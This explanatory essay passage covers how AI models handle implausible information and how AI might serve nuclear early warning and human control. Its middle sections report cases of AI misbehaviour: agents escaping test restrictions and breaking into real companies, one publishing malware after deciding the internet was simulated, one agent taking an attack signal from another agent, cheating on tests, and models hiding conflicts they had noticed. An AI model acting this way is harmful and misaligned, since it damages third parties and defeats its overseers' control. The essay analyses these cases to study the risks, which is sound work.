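Models that mentioned a conflict were much more likely to give the right answer. But Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro often noted the conflict in their reasoning and left it out of the answer. Many chatbots hide the reasoning by default, so the user might not learn that the model had noticed a problem.

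The researchers also asked the models to use the false documents in realistic tasks, such as updating a personal blog or drafting an official leaflet. The models separately rated each document's plausibility. For the least plausible documents, they did the task about 80% of the time and nearly always pointed out the conflict. For the most plausible, they nearly always did the task but pointed out the conflict only about 25% of the time.

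When faced with these conflicts, Claude Sonnet 5 often refused the task, and it accounted for almost all of the change in how often the models did what they were asked. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the false claim more often than any other model. Higher stakes made these two models less likely to do the task but made little or no difference to the other three.

When a model doesn't flag a plausible document, that is therefore only weak evidence that the document is sound. Suppose 10% of such documents contain a serious error, and the model flags 25% of those and none of the others. An unflagged document still has a 7.7% chance of containing one.

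Models, not experts, rated the claims' plausibility, so it is unsurprising that they objected more to claims they found implausible. But Luo and colleagues also found that a model sometimes rated a document as fully plausible when asked directly, then objected to it when asked to use it. Asking a model whether a report is plausible may therefore not reveal how it will respond when asked to use the report.

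The experiment also could not show how often models reject true information that contradicts what they learned in training, because every contradictory document was false. A model that always answered from memory would have scored perfectly, but it would also have denied Maduro's capture. The researchers also included documents that supported the right answers, and models occasionally reported nonexistent conflicts with them. But those documents agreed with what the models had already learned, so they were much easier to accept than true news that contradicts it.

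### True discoveries and plausible falsehoods

*Autolearn* (Choi, 2026) tested Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, on true information that was new to it. The study used 60 science passages. Twenty contained known facts, 20 described real discoveries made after the model's training cutoff, and 20 contained plausible falsehoods.

Choi first measured how well the model predicted each passage. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its surprise at a passage is:

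surprise = average of −log P(token | the text before it)

A score of 1.25 means the model typically gave the actual next token a probability of about 29%, and a score of 2.2 means about 11%.

The model then checked each surprising passage by writing questions about it, answering them and judging whether the answers were consistent with its own knowledge. Choi excluded one falsehood from this check's results because it overlapped with a known passage.

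| Passages | Average surprise | Passed the whole check |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts | 1.25 | Not checked |
| New discoveries | About 2.2 | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Plausible falsehoods | About 2.2 | 13 of 19 (68%) |

Surprise separated familiar passages from unfamiliar ones but not true passages from false ones. Passing the check also revealed little about truth, multiplying the odds that a passage was true by only about 1.02. The check's results could also change between runs, as when one discovery passed one of two questions in one run and all 18 in another.

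Choi designed the falsehoods to be as surprising as the discoveries, so the equal surprise scores are partly a result of the design. With so few passages, the study could have missed a difference of 20 percentage points in the check. A larger model would know more science and might notice more errors, but a model often cannot tell from its training data how an experiment done after the cutoff turned out. It needs an outside source, just as the chatbots needed a web search to learn about the raid.

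### Mistaking real use for a test

When Gemini 3 decided that its search results were part of a test, it showed what researchers call evaluation awareness. This means that a model concludes, correctly or not, that it is being tested, often because the scenario looks contrived. The preliminary study *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* lists clues that models notice, including words such as "testbed", a tool for submitting answers, a harmful request and an excessively formal user.

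OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning, from outside a scenario's story, about how people assess or oversee it. It reports that such reasoning increased across alignment tests, capability tests and games. It also warns that models may stop expressing this reasoning legibly, so researchers who count written remarks about tests may miss some cases.

Suspecting a test can be reasonable, because developers do use invented scenarios. But the same clue justifies much less suspicion after a model's release. Suppose an odd detail appears in 50% of tests and 2% of real conversations, a likelihood ratio of 25. If half of the scenarios a model meets during development are tests, the detail makes a test about 96% likely. If only one conversation in 100 is a test after release, that probability falls to about 20%. A model that still assumed the base rate from its development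 would wrongly treat many real users as part of a test.

*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on LessWrong, describes what happened when its writer asked Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. Google's instructions to the model gave the correct date, 18 November 2025, but in its reasoning the model treated the date as part of a fictional scenario. It also treated OpenAI's GPT-5 as a made-up model. In another conversation, it even reasoned that Gemini 3 did not exist.

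A model that treats a newsletter as fiction does little harm if it still edits well. But doubting that a situation is real can make a model more willing to do damage if it thinks it is in a harmless exercise. Some readers of *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* joked that such doubts could make AI safer, because a model that always suspected a test would always behave well. That assumes the model thinks the test is about its behaviour.

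### Real companies mistaken for an exercise

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows that models have mistaken real surroundings for a simulation. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into real organisations' systems. The six runs made up three incidents, each involving a different model. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional computer system and find a hidden piece of information. They had been told that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but it was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner.

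| Model | Reasoning about its surroundings | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Eventually recognised in all four runs that the target was real, and in two decided that it must still be part of the exercise | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Considered that it might be on the real internet, but concluded that it was in a simulation | Continued |
| An internal research model | Treated real systems as simulated for most of the run, then concluded that its target was real | Stopped |

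Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public website. Early in the run, it had correctly reasoned that this would be an attack, and "NOT okay", if the internet were real. It then found two reasons to think that the internet was simulated. It did not recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, and the computers showed a date in 2026. According to Anthropic, the model treated the date as proof that someone had staged the environment.

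The date was almost no evidence of a simulation. It really was 2026, and a simulation would probably show the current date too, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. The unfamiliar organisations were also weak evidence, because a model can easily fail to recognise real organisations that are new or rare in its training data. Gemini 3 made a similar mistake when it treated 2026 dates in search results as signs of satire.

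After that, Mythos 5 never reconsidered. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the software in the hour or so before the website's security systems removed it. When automated security scanners installed the software, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise. That explanation could account for almost any real-world response, so no response was likely to change the model's conclusion.

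Anthropic argues that the models' false belief was "arguably" reasonable, because their instructions ruled out internet access and good tests often contain realistic targets. This is a fair defence of their first assumption, but a much weaker defence of what Mythos 5 did after it recognised the danger. It does not excuse Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the company was real. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed about its environment.

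Mythos 5 could have avoided the attack without deciding whether the internet was real. If harming a real organisation were 1,000 times as bad as failing the exercise, publishing the software would make sense only with less than about a 0.1% chance that the internet was real. An unfamiliar name and an unexpected date could not justify that much confidence that it was simulated.

Only the newest of the three models stopped, though Anthropic says even this model went further than it should have. The company warns against concluding too much from this, because the models faced different situations and the incidents were not a controlled experiment.

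The agents in a separate incident at OpenAI do not seem to have made the same mistake. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how its models escaped the restrictions on a test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reasoning OpenAI quotes shows that some agents knew they were attacking a real company. One wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized." Better judgement about what was real would therefore not have been enough to stop them. OpenAI attributes the incident to other causes, including cheating on tests, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, and goals agents adopted from one another.

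### Suspicion of a persuasive case for drastic action

Doubt about one's own conclusions can also prevent harm. Anthropic's published guidance for Claude says that a persuasive case for drastic action should itself raise suspicion. This can follow from Bayes' rule if drastic action is rarely right and convincing arguments for it are usually false, even though a good argument is normally a reason to accept its conclusion.

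Suppose that in 10 million conversations, drastic action is right in 100, and each of those contains a convincing case for it. In another 10,000, a manipulator or the model's own faulty reasoning produces an equally convincing case for an action that would be wrong. A convincing case then raises the probability that drastic action is right from 0.001% to about 1%. The case does support the action, but there is still about a 99% chance that it came from manipulation or faulty reasoning.

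Sometimes a stronger argument should reduce a model's confidence. A manipulator can try thousands of arguments on a model and keep the one that works best, while real emergencies tend to produce incomplete and confusing evidence. If half of the false cases in the example seem flawless but only a tenth of the genuine ones do, a flawless case has a 0.2% chance of being genuine. Petrov reasoned similarly when he found the strength and clarity of the missile alert suspicious.

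One of the agents in the Hugging Face incident would have benefited from this kind of suspicion. It had paused because it reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on a shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the other agent was part of the attack and had no authority to approve it. An urgent message from that agent was much stronger evidence that something was wrong than that the attack was authorised.

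Mythos 5 is a harder case because "this is only a simulation" doesn't sound like a drastic conclusion. It became drastic because it removed the model's only stated objection to an attack. To catch such mistakes, a model would have to judge how drastic an action is by the effects the action would have if the surroundings were real. It should also be especially suspicious of any argument that the harm doesn't count.

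The inference is weaker where drastic action is often necessary. If drastic action were right in 10,000 of the 10 million conversations instead of 100, a convincing case for it would be right half the time. A model that monitors a chemical plant, for example, might regularly have good reason to recommend an emergency shutdown. Treating every strong case for a shutdown as a sign of manipulation would be dangerous there.

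Suspicion is safe only if refusing to act does little harm. Israeli leaders in 1973 had strong evidence of an attack, and waiting for certainty left their army without most of its reserves. An enemy who knows that a model distrusts urgent and dramatic messages could also mix false ones in with a true warning so that the model dismisses them all.

The guidance concerns what a model should do, so it would be a mistake to apply it to every surprising fact. A chatbot takes no drastic action when it tells a user that news organisations are reporting a president's capture. ChatGPT had no comparable reason to be suspicious of the news about Maduro, because believing it would not have required the model to do anything dangerous.

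## What to do with an output that seems implausible

The right response to a doubtful output depends on how likely the output is to be true and how much harm each possible mistake would do. For example, a doubtful alarm can be strong enough to justify waking the bomber crews but far too weak to justify launching a missile.

### The cost threshold

The earlier rule for responding to alarms applies to any output, and it comes from comparing average costs. If p is the probability that the output is true, acting costs (1 − p)C on average, where C is the cost of a false alarm. Doing nothing costs pM, where M is the cost of a miss. Acting is therefore better when:

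pM > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides and dividing by C + M gives the threshold:

p > C / (C + M)

The table applies this to two responses to a missile alarm. The costs are invented, and only the ratio between them matters.

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Cost of not responding if the attack is real | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irreversible strike | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |
| Sending crews to their aircraft | 1 | 100 | 1% |

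A strike in response to a false alarm would start a nuclear war. Holding back during a real attack would do much less harm if the country has submarines or other forces that can retaliate later. But starting the bombers' engines in a false alarm only wastes fuel and a night's sleep, while all the bombers could be destroyed if they stay parked during a real attack.

A plausibility check changes a decision only when it moves the probability across a threshold for action. In the invented crisis from earlier, a report of five missiles had a 2% chance of being true, or 28% if limited attacks are more common. A report of a mass attack had a 93% chance. All three probabilities are high enough to justify sending the crews to their aircraft, but even 93% is too low to justify a strike. Two officers who disagree completely about how the enemy would start a war should therefore agree about what to do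 that night.

Strategic Air Command acted roughly this way in June 1980, when its crews started their engines although NORAD saw no sign of a launch. The rules for warning troops in a war zone are similar. The Nautilus Institute analysed a redacted American instruction on missile warning and found that these rules allow some false warnings in order to give more time to alert people.

Some precautions are themselves dangerous, however. In the early 1980s, Soviet intelligence looked for signs that the United States was preparing to attack, and crews running to their bombers would have been one. If that danger raised the harm of a false alarm from 1 to 5, the threshold would rise to nearly 5%, and the 2% report would no longer justify the precaution. Telephoning another command post does not carry this danger.

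The 99% threshold also depends on rating the harm of a miss as low. Leaders who feared that an attack would destroy their ability to retaliate might rate that harm at 1,000 instead of 10, which would lower the threshold to 50%. The report of a mass attack would then justify a strike, even though the strike would have a 7% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. If a country's forces can survive an attack, the threshold stays high even if its warning system is poor.

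### What waiting is worth

Holding is useful when later evidence could change the decision. For the frightened leaders with the 50% threshold, striking at once on the report of a mass attack carries a 7% chance of a loss of 1,000, or an average loss of 70. They could instead wait for an independent radar that detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm one time in 1,000. If the radar confirmed the attack, the probability of an attack would rise to about 99.99%. If a working radar detected nothing, the probability would fall to 12% and they would not strike.

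Waiting for the second sensor, the radar, reduces the average loss from 70 to about 9. Nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the small chance that the radar misses a real attack. But this assumes that the leaders can still strike after waiting. If a real attack had more than about a 7% chance of destroying that ability while they waited, striking at once would have the lower average loss.

The timing makes this worse. Osborn's *Pentagon Seeks New AI-Enabled Tech to Destroy Enemy ICBMs* says commanders have at most 20 to 30 minutes to destroy a land-based missile. A ground radar can't detect the missile until it rises above the radar's horizon. The Soviet radars were 15 minutes behind the satellites, so about half of a 30-minute flight would have been over before they could confirm anything. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast might arrive too soon for radar confirmation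 to be useful.

Early in an attack, then, satellites may be the only sensors that have detected anything. A second satellite viewing from another angle is a less independent check than radar, because it relies on the same physics as the first, but its evidence arrives while there is still time to use it.

### Checks that can only stop an action

A second judge, human or machine, can have the power only to halt an action, or to start one as well. Suppose each of two judges accepts 1% of false alarms and 95% of real attacks, and their mistakes are independent. The table shows the results for the costs given above if half of all alarms are real.

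| Arrangement | Acts on false alarms | Acts on real attacks | Average cost per alarm, strike | Average cost per alarm, sending crews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 1% | 95% | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| Both must agree | 0.01% | 90% | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| Either can act | 2% | 99.8% | 10.0 | 0.1 |

Requiring every sensor and officer to agree before acting gives each one a veto. This is the best rule for launching a strike but the worst for sending crews to their aircraft. A check on an irreversible action should therefore be able to stop the action but not start it, while any one sensor or officer should be able to trigger an easily reversed precaution.

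Nuclear states already use vetoes of this kind. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes safeguards that require more than one party's agreement to commit the force, or that let subordinates refuse an order on narrow grounds such as legality. Torges suggests adapting these safeguards for military AI, but notes that the leaders who usually have to agree to them often resist being constrained.

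There is also a case for letting machines retaliate without human approval. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy cannot frighten an automatic system out of retaliating, which might deter an attack. But nobody could then call off a response to a false alarm, such as sunlight on a cloud mistaken for a missile launch.

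The evidence for vetoes is mostly this arithmetic and the record of American crews, who recognised every known false alarm in time. No experiment has compared the arrangements in a realistic warning centre. The arithmetic is also wrong if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. An officer who has learned to approve whatever a model recommends adds almost no protection, and two copies of one model may be little better than one. An enemy can also exploit a veto by making a real attack look harmless, as with the drones disguised as birds.

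### Assumptions written down in advance

Petrov's superiors had taught him before that night to expect any attack to be massive. The Israeli theory that Egypt would wait for better aircraft was also settled long before the war, and the analysts kept to it while the evidence against it grew. Deciding on an assumption early therefore doesn't guarantee that it is right.

The main advantage of recording the assumption in advance is that other people can dispute it while there is time, as Smith wished readers of the Cuba estimate had been able to do. Planners can also check whether the assumption affects the response. If they cannot agree whether 1% or 20% of real attacks would involve five missiles, they can record both figures and calculate the response for each. If both give the same response, nobody has to settle the argument during an alarm. Otherwise, the officer knows in advance not to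 decide based on the number of missiles alone.

Pressure is more likely to distort improvised reasoning than written assumptions. The crew of the Vincennes improvised explanations that each fitted the attack they expected. Language models can also be inconsistent. One used to monitor driving reversed its verdict when researchers listed the same objects in a different order. A written figure would at least stay the same between runs. These are only indirect reasons for preferring written assumptions, because the studies did not compare them with improvised ones.

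The written version should state what would make it wrong and when someone must review it. It should also stay secret, so that an attacker cannot plan around it.

### The evidence or only the report

A judge who sees only a finished report can consider whether its story makes sense, but can't easily find out where the story came from. The evidence favors showing the judge more, and it is stronger than the evidence on the other two choices. In 1979, officers who received data straight from the sensors noticed within a minute that NORAD's display was wrong. Yuan and colleagues' program for reconciling forecasts did much better when it could read the reasoning behind them. The false report about a Chinese ship in 2026 spread far partly because it looked like any other report.

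An air strike on an elementary school in Minab, on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating writes that outdated data in Maven, the Pentagon's AI command system, was the likely cause. Palantir, which makes Maven, has since changed it to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. This could catch outdated data, but only if newer data exist and the review uses them. A human reviewer would need to see the date of the evidence as well as the recommendation.

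Reading raw evidence takes time and can distract a judge from other work. A sensible compromise is to show the few most important readings, with their source and age, before the system's verdict, so that the judge forms an opinion first.

### What governments have promised

Most public commitments on AI and nuclear weapons concern the decision to strike. In November 2024, China and the United States agreed to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a UN General Assembly resolution passed in December 2025, quotes this agreement and a broader promise by France and Britain that covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". Informing a decision seems to include early warning.

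In the resolution, the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI, and urged nuclear states to declare that such systems would not "autonomously initiate" decisions to use the weapons. The committee vote on the draft was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the nine included the United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea. France and Britain voted no even though the text cited their own policy with approval. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

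On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons made a similar appeal at a UN conference. All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*).

Section 1638 of the American defence act for 2025 is a statement of policy. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes its principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped to draft the policy, says it still allows AI in early warning.

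In June 2026 a Senate committee approved stricter language in its draft of the next defence act. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft prohibits using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft also requires ways for people to intervene and stop autonomous weapons and military AI in general. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, but the draft does not.

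These rules decide who compares the probability of an attack with the threshold. Except for the French and British promise, they have little to do with who calculates that probability. If a model puts the probability of an attack at 99.9% and there are six minutes left, the president still makes the decision, but the model's output has almost determined it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that excessive deference can reduce a human decision-maker to watching the AI decide.

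### The Pentagon's plan to combine its sensors

Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI in nuclear operations is a lower priority for the Pentagon than uses such as planning and intelligence analysis, though work continues on areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems.

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, asked companies for software to track space and missile threats. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* describes a system that would combine satellite images, radar, live video and classified intelligence reports, attribute events to particular actors, and issue alerts with confidence scores. Results should appear within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably within two. The alerts could go to an analyst who decides, to a person who supervises,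 or into an automated process.

The announcement does not mention nuclear warning, and *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the project as missile defence. In missile defence, acting on a fairly doubtful alarm can make sense because firing an interceptor at nothing usually does far less harm than letting a warhead through, although Peck notes that interceptors are scarce. The potential harm from a false alarm is much greater when the target could be a friendly aircraft, as the Patriot batteries showed in 2003.

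Using a system like this for nuclear warning would require care. Software that merges satellite and radar data into one alert adds a way for both to be wrong at once, and may hide that one sensor has detected nothing. DIU asks for transparent reasoning and a record of where the data came from, which would help. Officers would also need a way to check the sensors without going through the software, as they had in 1979.

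Faster processing would help less than it seems to, because it can save an analyst minutes of sorting through data but can't make a missile rise above a radar's horizon any sooner. DIU's announcement also sets a limit for delay but none for false alarms, which matter more than delay when real attacks are so rare.

### Faulty sensors and political context

The best argument for AI in nuclear warning is that it could find faults in the equipment. Agahi points out that technical failures have caused several false alarms. A program could have warned Petrov that his satellite, the missile fields and the sun were in line, or detected in 1980 that the missile counts consisted of 2s and 0s. Neither task requires knowledge of politics. An officer can also check a claim that a satellite is pointing towards the sun much more easily than a claim about what an American president wants.

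Such a program would be best at recognising faults that resemble earlier ones. The engineers at Thule did not anticipate radar echoes from the moon, so training a model on their records would not have prepared it for them. The Federation of American Scientists adds that an attacker could distort early warning by tampering with training data or feeding a model misleading inputs, and that people might not notice because large models are opaque.

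Agahi also gives the main opposing argument, that AI systems may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a threat. Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat, accepts that AI might identify threats more accurately. But he warned in November 2026 that its speed could leave less time for deliberation, and that governments would have to interpret the behaviour of complex machines as well as the intentions of other countries (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*).

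Some context is just record-keeping. A simple program that compared launches with a list of advance notices could have accounted for the Norwegian rocket of 1995 without judging anyone's motives. Judging motives is harder, and people with plenty of political knowledge got it badly wrong in 1962 and 1973. Their mistakes are a reason not to assume that a human judge will do well, but they aren't evidence that a model would do better.

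There is therefore a stronger case for using AI to check sensors and records than to judge whether an enemy would attack. The DAF-MIT AI Accelerator, a research partnership between the US Air Force and MIT, describes how machine learning at the Air Force's nuclear surveillance centre lets experts concentrate on the most important data. Even this sorting needs supervision, because experts who see only what the software selects can't notice when it wrongly rejects something. Somebody should regularly examine a sample of what it discards.

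### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, wants governments to look for such weaknesses before an alarm reveals them. In a report by NTI (2025), its advisers raised the concern that keeping a "human in the loop" might be necessary but insufficient. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for every nuclear-armed country to carry out regular, independent fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These reviews examine how well nuclear and related systems prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use.

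NTI thinks AI may have undermined three assumptions that earlier reviews could make: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central and that engineers can test the technology adequately. It also wants governments to find out where AI already affects nuclear decisions, including through intelligence analysis and cyber operations that are not formally part of nuclear command. That would be a large job, since the Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) cites estimates that the American command network alone contains more than 200 systems.

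A review can make "human control" testable. Reviewers could feed a false alarm into an exercise and see whether officers notice that radar has detected nothing, then repeat the exercise with a small but real attack. They could also shorten the time available until officers simply accept the model's answer, which would show how many minutes human control requires. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly calls for international agreements to turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

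The Senate committee's draft would help fill one gap, the lack of figures on how systems fail, by creating a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in autonomous weapons and military AI. It would also make the Pentagon's office for operational testing responsible for showing that these systems work against adaptive enemies. The Pentagon proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds in its budget request for the year.
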